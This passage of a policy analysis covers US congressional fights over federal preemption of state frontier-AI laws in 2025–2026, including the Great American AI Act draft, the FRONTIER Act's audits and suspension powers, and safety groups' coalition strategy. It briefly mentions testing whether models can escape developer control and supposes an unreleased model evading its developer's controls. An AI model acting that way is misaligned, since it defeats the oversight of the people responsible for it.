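Blackburn promised that her rulebook would cover all of Mike Davis's "four Cs", including protection for conservatives. But safety groups want a narrow test of whether a model can escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. An office with the power to block a model's release could also examine the model's politics, and each party has reason to fear how the other would use that power. Schachtel warned that people hostile to conservatives would write the safety standards.

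The administration's treatment of AI companies in 2026 lends some support to that worry from the other side. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for "any lawful purpose", Gizmodo reports. The White House also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but applied less scrutiny to an OpenAI model that was nearly as capable, according to Kahn. The government was already approving some releases without published criteria. A testing law that set out criteria could reduce favouritism if they were free of political bias.

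Age checks are easier to enact than testing but do much less for the safety groups, because an operator can verify a user's age without anyone examining what the model can do. *American Innovation*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, lists age verification among "light-touch" ways of protecting children. A senator who votes for age checks can tell parents that he has regulated AI, and may then be less willing to take on the industry again.

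Humans First has gained more supporters over data centres than over frontier testing. The group held a national day of protest in July and planned a bus tour for September through states with close midterm races. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to cause trouble for Republican candidates there. At the July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people demonstrating against a data centre in heavy rain. None of those interviewed seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. They wanted to stop the data centre, but a developer that loses one site can train the same model at another.

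The group also lost support on the right because of the campaign. Liberals brought anti-Trump signs to the July protests, which gave conservative critics more evidence for the astroturf charge. The America First Policy Institute has published an article calling concern about AI's water use a hoax.

In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Kremer later called foreign nationals at AI companies a national security threat, and she could point to the FBI's recent arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Stricter export controls could weaken the argument that safety rules would let China take the lead. Visa limits would be harder for safety groups to accept, because the limits would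 also apply to foreign safety researchers.

### What blocking and enacting require

Opponents of preemption needed a bare majority of the Senate to remove the moratorium and 41 senators to stop the defence-bill rider. They did not need the president's support for either.

A testing law needs a majority in the House, 60 senators to end debate, and Trump's signature. Its supporters could not easily avoid the 60-vote requirement through budget reconciliation, because a duty to submit models for testing has little to do with federal spending and would probably break the Byrd Rule. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

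The November 2026 elections made it easier to get a testing law through Congress. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat supported the law, they would need four Republican senators to end debate, about as many as firmly opposed the moratorium in 2025. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump remains president until January 2029, so a testing law before then almost certainly depends on his consent.

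The Republicans who voted against preemption are not reliable votes for federal safety testing. A senator who defended his state's power to legislate does not thereby have a reason to support a new federal regulator, and may object to one. Shared opposition was enough to defeat the moratorium, but it would not be enough to pass a testing law, which would have to state which models it covers, who tests them, whether a bad result stops a release, and what happens to stricter state laws.

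Each of those choices could lose the alliance some supporters. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had already fought over who should do the testing under Trump's voluntary order, Kahn reports. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) to use CAISI at least as a technical adviser until Congress could create a dedicated agency. The choice of agency matters because CAISI's experts may not have access to classified information that would help them judge some threats.

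Conditions for a testing law were nonetheless better in December 2026 than at any time since the alliance formed. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, although the poll did not ask about the two separately. Leading the Future, a political committee that investors and executives initially funded with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, had reported no new donations in the quarter before the election. Hashim and Irwin found that committees favouring AI safety had instead become a major source of campaign money.

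In November, House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Members plan to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. They would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out what happened and advise Congress. After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, representatives would then have a source of information besides the company involved.

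The caucus could give safety groups Republican partners who do not depend on Bannon's audience. But its members make up only about 6 percent of the House, and committees and party leaders, not the caucus, decide which bills get a vote. Some incoming committee chairs were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their authority over the subject.

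## The 2026 bills that traded federal safety rules for preemption

Opponents of the 2025 moratorium complained that Congress would override state AI laws and put nothing in their place. In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules in exchange. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most detailed offer. They published a long draft in June and introduced a narrower bill in July. In November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan began rewriting the bill to leave stricter state laws in force.

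### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had ordered in December. Like his order, it sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, praised the framework's urgency but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

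After failing to pass preemption through the budget and defence bills, its supporters needed another bill to attach it to. House Republican leaders and the administration planned to add it to a package of children's online safety bills, which they hoped both parties would support, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Child-safety campaigners would then have had to accept the loss of state AI laws to get federal protections. Trump had promised to exempt state child-safety laws, but campaigners had reason to doubt him because his officials had opposed Utah's HB 286 by March.

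Senator Blackburn proposed her own federal law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which is mentioned in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July 2025 she had objected only to the timing of preemption, and she would accept it if a federal law protected the groups she cared about. The alliance could therefore no longer count on the senator whose change of mind had mattered most in 2025.

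### The Great American AI Act

A preemption bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that only a bipartisan compromise could override state AI laws, whatever the president did by executive order. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that she agreed to join because Anthropic had announced Mythos, the model whose hacking ability also pushed Trump's officials towards a testing order.

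On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft with two more members from each party. In a joint article, they wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of the draft concerned workforce training, cybersecurity and research, but its first title traded safety rules for preemption.

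The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) placed its main duties on companies that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had earned over $500 million in the previous year. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. These companies would have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The draft would have established CAISI in law with $100 million a year for three years. It also protected whistleblowers, who could have won back their jobs and twice their lost pay.

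The penalties were much harsher than the states'. The maximum was $1 million per violation, and each day counted as a new violation, so a company that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and could sue companies under the federal law.

The strongest provision would have required an independent verification organisation, licensed by CAISI, to examine each large developer twice a year. Illinois will require auditors to check whether a company follows its own framework. The federal auditors would also have judged whether the framework was good enough, by assessing whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

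The draft defined that phrase as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be a lenient test. If an auditor multiplied the cost of a disaster by its probability, a model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits could pass with a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss would be only $100 billion. A cautious auditor could give more weight to mass deaths, but the draft did not require it.

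An auditor who found that a company's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have had seven days to refer the case to the attorney general. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the company to comply, but no official could have ordered it to withdraw a model without going to court. Another clause would have barred federal and state governments from regulating a company based on information it had given CAISI, so a company could have cited the clause to keep its disclosures out of later rules.

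### The three-year freeze

In return, section 121 would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a company does before it releases a model, such as choosing the aims of training, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could have kept their generally applicable laws, common law remedies and any law that applied from the moment of release.

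The freeze was much narrower than the 2025 House moratorium. It would have let Tennessee keep enforcing the ELVIS Act and California keep enforcing its law on companion chatbots. But it covered every AI model, while the federal rules that came with it covered only the largest.

Trahan's office said the bill would displace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office also named California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, on watermarking AI-made content. A musician or novelist can use an AB 2013 summary to find out whether a company may have trained on their work.

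If Congress did not renew the freeze, it would have lapsed after three years and the states would have recovered their powers. The audit requirement and CAISI's legal basis would have lapsed at the same time.

### Who opposed and backed the draft

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran an advertising campaign aimed at Trahan, and its head, Brad Carson, warned of a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI targeted her rather than Obernolte; it had the most influence over a Democrat like her, who depended on progressive voters and donors. Demand Progress, a progressive member of the alliance, organised a letter from more than 130 groups opposing the plan.

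The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to the preemption clause, as did the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions. House Democrats objected too. The leaders of their commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). One of those leaders, Ted Lieu of California, had previously led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

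On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Only about 50 Republican legislators had signed the March letter to Trump about Utah, so Republican resistance in state legislatures had not weakened after the White House took a side. Doug Fiefia, who had sponsored the Utah bill, was among the signatories.

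The legislators warned that industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. A company might have challenged California's chatbot law, which requires safeguards for minors, by arguing that the only way to build the safeguards was to retrain the model, so the state was regulating development. California would have had a good defense, because the draft explicitly protected laws that apply to products after release. But it would still have had to go to court, and a smaller state might have chosen not to pass such a law.

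Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore warned Trahan that the draft could gut the state's data privacy protections. This objection was weaker because the draft preserved generally applicable laws, though it would have had more force if the state had been defending a privacy rule written specifically for AI training data.

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry as well as from labour and civil society. The White House had been sceptical of any bill that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan therefore faced opposition both to the preemption and to the safety rules offered in exchange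 for it.

The safety groups were divided. ARI campaigned against the draft, while the Institute for Law & AI argued for improving it. The institute's main reason was that the government was already controlling frontier models without due process for the companies, using older powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind". Congress could correct that only by passing a law.

The draft offered populist conservatives part of what they wanted. Mike Davis wanted any federal law to address the "four Cs": children, communities, conservatives and creators. The draft left states free to protect children and to let communities resist data centres. For conservatives, it ordered only a study of how federal agencies press AI companies over speech, and creators would have lost AB 2013, which it preempted. None of this would have satisfied those who opposed preemption on principle,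 as Marjorie Taylor Greene had in 2025.

Trahan answered the criticism by inviting changes. She told reporters on 9 June that she would not have started "if I didn't believe that something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, according to Saxena. Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The House Science Committee approved the bills on research and technology in July. Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with the same four co-sponsors.

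OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach that week. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress could pass it.

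The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into three tiers and adds duties at each one:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it follows the framework. To count as large, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
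- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it reaches some companies that the state laws mostly miss. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million would have the duties of a large developer under the bill. It would avoid the main duties under the state laws because it earned less than $500 million a year.

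The bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. The state laws set no such minimum, so a careless company can comply with them while promising little. A demanding federal minimum would prevent that. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exempt more companies, but could not lower them. Better training methods may soon produce dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could extend the law to them.

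### The power to suspend a model

In a major addition to the June draft, the bill would let the secretary of commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licensed auditor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The secretary could then replace the provisional order with a final one lasting 90 days and renew it by making a new finding each time. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

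Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. After that, the company could sue only in the federal district court in Washington. The company would therefore have little protection during the first 45 days against a secretary who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons.

However, the procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That responds to the Institute for Law & AI's complaint about improvised powers. Officials could still act on other grounds, such as a dispute over a military contract.

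This falls short of what Bannon and the other signatories of the Humans First letter requested in May, because a company would not need approval before releasing a model. But it goes further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would let a developer release a model that had done badly in federal tests.

### What the July bill would displace

Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The savings clauses still let states enforce generally applicable laws, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

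AB 2013 would probably survive, because a summary of training data has little to do with catastrophic risk. Few other state laws fall within the three areas, apart from those on frontier safety. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause targets statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Obernolte and Trahan had met the objections of artists, privacy advocates and most other critics by narrowing preemption until it covered little except the laws the safety groups had won.

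They also removed the time limit. Keith reports that in December Fiefia was still complaining that a three-year freeze was too long. Under the July clause, Congress would have to pass another law to give the power back.

The clause could also displace state rules for companies that no federal rule covers. In the first two areas, it refers to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models, but for incident reporting it refers to safety incidents "involving an AI model". If a state required developers of smaller models to report safety incidents, a company could claim that the clause displaced that requirement. The state could reply that the clause's heading mentions only frontier AI.

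| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Trained a model above 10^26 operations and earned over $500 million in a year | Trained a model above 10^26 operations, and in three years earned over $50 million and spent $1 billion on AI |
| Audit of whether the company follows its framework | Twice a year | Every year |
| Outside judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate | Twice a year, for the same companies | Continuing, but only for the very largest companies |
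| Government power to suspend a model | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million a day per violation | $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| State laws displaced | Any law specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
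| State laws left in force | General laws, and any law that applies from release onwards | General laws, rules for users of AI, protection of minors, state purchasing |
| Length of preemption | Three years | Permanent |

The narrower clause won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI developers, had been concerned about the June draft. In a statement from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", but still wanted changes. Another person quoted there called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. On 28 July, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill. CCIA was not one of them, Broadband Breakfast notes, although the bill contained the kind of national standard the association had sought.

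### Floor preemption after the November elections

On 19 November, 16 days after the elections, Trahan published a new summary of the bill in which "floor preemption" replaced section 9(b). This would preempt state laws weaker than the federal rules but keep more protective ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

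The elections weakened Trahan's reason to accept preemption. In July, Republicans controlled the committees and the House schedule, so she needed a Republican partner to get a vote on safety rules, and Obernolte wanted preemption. From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, so Trahan no longer has to override stricter state laws to get a House vote. A Democrat who did so would have to explain it to the unions and state legislators who opposed the June draft.

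A federal floor is easy to apply to the minimum wage because a court only has to compare two numbers. Frontier safety laws have many parts, and a state law might be stricter than the federal one on incident reports but weaker on audits. If Congress required comparing the laws as a whole, a judge would have to decide which law protected people better overall. If it required comparing them part by part, a company would follow the stricter rule on each point. Part-by-part comparison is clearer and protects states better, but Trahan's summary leaves open who would make the comparison.

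At the December debate in Washington, Alan Butler of EPIC suggested that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them in federal law, leaving courts to resolve only direct conflicts, Keith reports. Preemption would then matter less, because states would have less reason to go further. Schruers, speaking for industry, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonised national approach. A federal floor would not guarantee one, because any state could later add a requirement.

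### Illinois's SB 315 under each clause

Illinois's law shows how much depends on the wording. It requires reports on new models, incident reports within 72 hours and whistleblower protection, and from 2028 it also requires a safety framework and a yearly audit.

Under the June draft, Illinois would probably have lost its framework and audit requirements, which mainly concern how a company assesses a model before release. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the freeze would have ended in late 2029, and the state would have lost about two years of audits. Illinois could have argued that its reports on new models survived, because a company owes one only when it releases a model. The state could still have demanded incident reports about a released chatbot, but not about an unreleased model that evaded its developer's controls, although the developer would have had to report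 that incident to the federal government. The whistleblower rules would probably have survived because they deal with employment. Trahan's office described the state laws as federalised without drawing these distinctions, while DLA Piper wrote that the clause could preempt them.

Under section 9(b) of the July bill, Illinois would lose its requirements for a framework, model reports, incident reports and an audit, with no date set for restoring them. It would probably keep only the whistleblower rules. The state might argue that its obligations were not "new", because Governor Pritzker signed them in July 2026, before any federal law. A company would reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Trahan's summary names SB 315 as a target, which supports the company's reading.

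Most of the largest developers would then face federal duties at least as strict as those Illinois had imposed, but some smaller ones would not. For example, Illinois would require a company that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over the past three years to hire an auditor. The federal bill would not, because the company had spent less than $1 billion, and Section 9(b) would stop Illinois from imposing its own requirement.

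Under Trahan's floor, if Congress compared the laws part by part, Illinois could still audit that company. The well-funded start-up that avoids Illinois's main duties would have to follow the federal ones. Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal deadline were longer. Utah, which has no frontier law, would get the federal minimum without passing its own law, and Fiefia could still propose a stricter one.

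### What happened to the bills

Saxena reports that Obernolte told a broadband industry conference on 17 September that the process was "frustratingly slow" and that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He also suggested combining the separate bills for a floor vote in December, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day he introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

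According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by 1 December and that she might go ahead without him. Republicans will control the House until January and have little reason to pass a version that their own sponsor has not accepted. Democrats can write their own version a few weeks later, so they have little reason to settle for the July one. If the House does not act by 3 January, the bill will lapse and Trahan will have to introduce it again.

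Supporters of preemption had tried to pass it through the annual defence bill a year earlier. In the 2026 negotiations, the AI dispute that Lau and colleagues describe was about limits on chip sales to China, which House leaders of both parties wanted to add.

Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably base legislation on their own AI framework, not on Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Her floor brings her closer to the Democrats who rejected the June draft, but Lieu and his colleagues could still prefer a bill they wrote themselves.

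Democrats will still need a few Republican votes in the Senate. Republicans who defended their states' laws in 2025, such as Hawley, could accept a federal floor more easily than a ceiling. Trump would be harder to persuade, because he has asked for a minimally burdensome national standard and a floor would let any state add requirements.

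## What safety advocates conceded

To defend states' power to pass frontier AI laws, safety groups campaigned alongside people who cared mainly about other issues. Some of the sharpest critics of that choice also want AI safety rules. They argue that the groups went quiet about catastrophic risk, lost the freedom to strike a deal, and entered damaging fights with the White House and the industry's donors. Opposing preemption would have caused some of these problems no matter who the groups worked with.

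### How often the campaign mentioned catastrophic risk

Three days after the Senate vote, the editor of Transformer called the result a victory for anti-tech groups but not particularly for AI safety. Later events have strengthened his point. A campaigner who tells senators that preemption is dangerous because of chatbots and deepfakes also shows them that they can reduce opposition by exempting those subjects and preempting the rest. In July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their preemption clause in much that way, until it displaced little except the frontier safety laws.

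The clearest case is the advertisements ARI aimed at Trahan a month earlier. In *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of AI, Anton Leicht writes that they ignored the safety rules in her draft and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias, but the bill ARI was attacking would have required outside audits of the largest AI companies twice a year.

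The table sets these advertisements beside other letters and campaigns by members of the alliance.

| Letter or campaign | Aim | Main subjects | Did it raise extreme risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Consumer Law Center letter, May 2025 | Stop the moratorium | A wide range of harms, including rents and civil rights | Yes, cyber attacks and biological weapons |
| Letter from more than 130 groups, June 2025 | Stop the moratorium | Children, artists, consumers and families | No |
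| Alliance for Secure AI advertisements, planned in summer 2025 | Warn conservatives about AI | Past warnings about superhuman AI | Yes |
| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Win federal testing | Biological weapons, infrastructure and financial markets | Yes |
| ARI advertisements, June 2026, as Leicht describes them | Stop the Trahan–Obernolte draft | Civil rights violations, murders and school shootings | No |
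| Letter from 26 attorneys general, September 2026 | Win federal testing and stop preemption | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Yes |

Members of the alliance talked freely about extreme risks when they argued for federal testing, but usually raised other issues when they argued against preemption. The consumer lawyers' letter of May 2025 shows, however, that they could mention biological weapons without losing their partners. ARI's advertisements were only part of the case against the June draft. Roll Call also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

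The industry's main election fund, Leading the Future, campaigned on the same subjects. In November 2025 its nonprofit arm began running advertisements that, according to Weigel, argued lawmakers could protect children, jobs and intellectual property by setting AI standards that let American companies win. Both sides chose subjects that voters already worried about, and a safety group fighting preemption alone would probably have done the same. The alliance did add one restriction, since a letter for 130 groups to sign can contain only what all of them accept.

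The quiet campaign does not seem to have pushed extreme risks out of politics. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, in his November 2026 victory speech, spoke of technology magnates who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's Mythos model probably did more than any campaign to bring those risks into politics.

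### Would a moratorium on extreme-risk laws have passed?

Transformer's editor also thought the Senate would probably have passed a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on extreme harms. He reasoned that Senator Blackburn had accepted the compromise when she believed it spared laws protecting children and performers, and dropped it only when she learned that it did not. Many of the groups allied with her also cared mainly about harms that states could still have regulated under a narrow ban.

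Judging by the vote count, this is likely but not certain. If Blackburn had been satisfied, the opponents would have had 47 Democrats, Hawley and Paul, and they would have needed both Ron Johnson and Susan Collins to reach 51. Even then, a single Democratic defection would have saved the moratorium. A defection was plausible, since a Democratic governor had vetoed SB 1047 nine months earlier.

Later events also suggest that state officials would fight less hard for this power than for others. In November 2026 the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to let the federal government oversee AI risks of national and international scope while states governed how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's frontier bill, divided the roles the same way in December.

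However, the governors and Fiefia wanted Washington to act on catastrophic risk, and a bare moratorium would have left nobody in charge of it. The moratorium's sponsors also had little reason to propose such a narrow ban in 2025, because it would have left in force nearly all the state laws that businesses complained about.

If Transformer's editor is right, a campaign about catastrophic risk alone would have lost, and the main losses would have been the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In that case, the safety groups gained much more from the broad message than they gave up. But they did not get a commitment from the senators who voted with them, because a vote to protect Tennessee's singers doesn't indicate how a senator would vote on model testing.

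### Leicht's case for a deal

In October 2025 Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, urged safety groups to make a deal with the supporters of preemption they had just defeated. Building on a proposal by Dean Ball, a commentator from outside the safety movement, he suggested that Congress pass a narrow but demanding law on frontier AI and override a somewhat wider set of state laws. Leicht thought the safety groups would need more than California's SB 53 written into federal law, at a minimum some light testing of models before release or modest regulation of the companies that build them.

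His argument starts from the premise that voters were becoming worried about jobs and children, and hardly at all about frontier risks. As those worries grew, unions and child-safety groups would gain influence within the coalition and AI safety groups would lose it. All of them could agree to stop a moratorium, because it threatened the laws each of them favoured. But a union has no reason to spend its influence on frontier rules if it can get a bill that deals only with jobs.

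Leicht expected that if industry objected to a popular bill about children or work, negotiators would first cut any clauses that safety groups had attached to it, because no powerful group would fight for them. He concluded that the safety groups should bargain early, while industry still feared the states and wanted a deal.

Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that the alliance stood in the way of a deal, because most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for a narrow frontier rule. Even talking to industry was risky, because if negotiations failed, safety groups would already have shown their partners that they were willing to trade. He suggested that organisations with weaker ties to the coalition explore terms privately first.

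The safety groups have generally preferred to wait. Leicht says they expect new state laws and growing public concern to keep improving the terms, so they think they should defeat early offers. He also gives the best political argument for staying close to their partners, which is that Democrats will lead the regulation of technology, and no Democrat can win by opposing labour, child-safety groups and public opinion together.

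Leicht accepted that waiting could stop preemption. In *The Night Before Preemption* (November 2025), he argued that waiting would do much less to produce a safety law, because most of the AI laws that would please voters have nothing to do with frontier risk.

### What waiting brought by November 2026

The terms on offer improved for safety advocates between June and November 2026, though not at every step. The July bill preempted far less than the June draft and added a power to suspend models, but it made preemption permanent. Trahan's November proposal set a floor that left stricter state laws in place.

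Objecting to the June draft seems to have helped. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the audit group AVERI wrote that the July bill incorporated "a lot of the feedback" on the draft. AVERI still wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Trahan's floor would largely meet that request, since a state law would stand as long as it was stricter than existing federal rules.

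On paper, the improvement is larger when measured against the deal Leicht proposed in October 2025, which would have accepted preemption beyond frontier safety in exchange for light testing. Nine months later, a Republican sponsored a bill that included licensed auditors and emergency suspension orders, and its preemption clause covered little beyond frontier safety.

Waiting deserves only part of the credit. Leicht seems to have been too pessimistic in doubting that "warning shots" would move Congress towards frontier rules. A co-sponsor of the July bill cited the Hugging Face breach, and Democrats then won both chambers. The safety groups could not have planned on either event, and if the election had gone differently, the July terms might have been the best they would get.

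None of this is law. The groups have exchanged a weak offer for a stronger one that Obernolte has not accepted. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," according to NDTV Profit, and President Trump would still have to sign it. In the meantime, there are no federal audits. But the groups are not wholly responsible for the delay, because Leicht himself thought the June draft would "in all likelihood" never have passed.

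The industry has more reason than the safety groups to regret the delay. Broadband Breakfast reports that the industry enters the new Congress after a series of setbacks. In Connecticut, for example, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after CCIA asked him to veto it.

Leicht's claim that the alliance could not accept a trade holds for the trade he had in mind, which involved broad preemption. A union or child-safety group would lose the state laws it cares about and get nothing in return. The July bill would preempt little more than the states' frontier laws in exchange for a federal frontier law. Unions and child-safety groups would lose almost nothing, so they would have little reason to block it, though the partners who defend states' rights on principle still would have one.

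Of the safety groups' concessions, their remaining loss of freedom to negotiate is the one most clearly due to the alliance. Without partners they could have negotiated with anyone, but they would have had little to offer, because Congress might already have overridden the states. Organisations outside the campaign were able to do some of the bargaining. While ARI advertised against the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI argued for improving it, which is close to the division of labour Leicht had recommended.

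In *The Flood* he also worried that a politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition about privacy or copyright might now keep quiet, having seen what happened to Trahan. So far few seem to have been frightened off. Trahan's co-sponsors from both parties stayed with her in July. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another AI bill, Lau and colleagues report. However, these examples can't show how many members decided against getting involved.

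### Sacks and the tech right

The safety groups needed Trump's consent for a federal testing law, but they had spent 2025 fighting his advisers. David Sacks, the most influential of them on AI, repeatedly denounced effective altruists and AI safety advocates. In a second essay from October 2025, Leicht argued that the safety groups risked helping replace the tech right with something worse.

Leicht wrote that Sacks and his allies at least understood the technology, and that the administration's AI Action Plan contained some useful safety measures. He thought populists with a poor grasp of AI would probably replace them. He dismissed the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, which had raised the safety groups' hopes, as the sort legislators propose when they do not have to govern. He also thought outsiders benefited from the split between the White House and Republicans in Congress, because each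 could slow the other.

But Leicht himself attributes little of Sacks's hostility to the alliance. Sacks could have attacked people who feared for jobs or children's mental health, whose views were further from his own, but Republican senators would have defended them. No Republican senator was an AI safety advocate, so attacking the safety groups was politically safe. On this account, Sacks attacked the groups because they had too few friends in the party, and allies such as Hawley and Bannon would be more likely to protect them than to provoke him. Leicht also mentions old Silicon Valley quarrels and mistakes by the safety movement, including hasty political alignments.

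An alliance with Bannon can hardly explain other attacks either. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Weigel that Alex Bores, the New York Democrat who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, was acting for the effective altruism movement. The White House was also reportedly annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against the moratorium, but Anthropic was lobbying on its own behalf.

The alliance did make Sacks's job harder. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented Big Tech, with interests "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Safety groups alone could not have made that criticism credible to Republicans.

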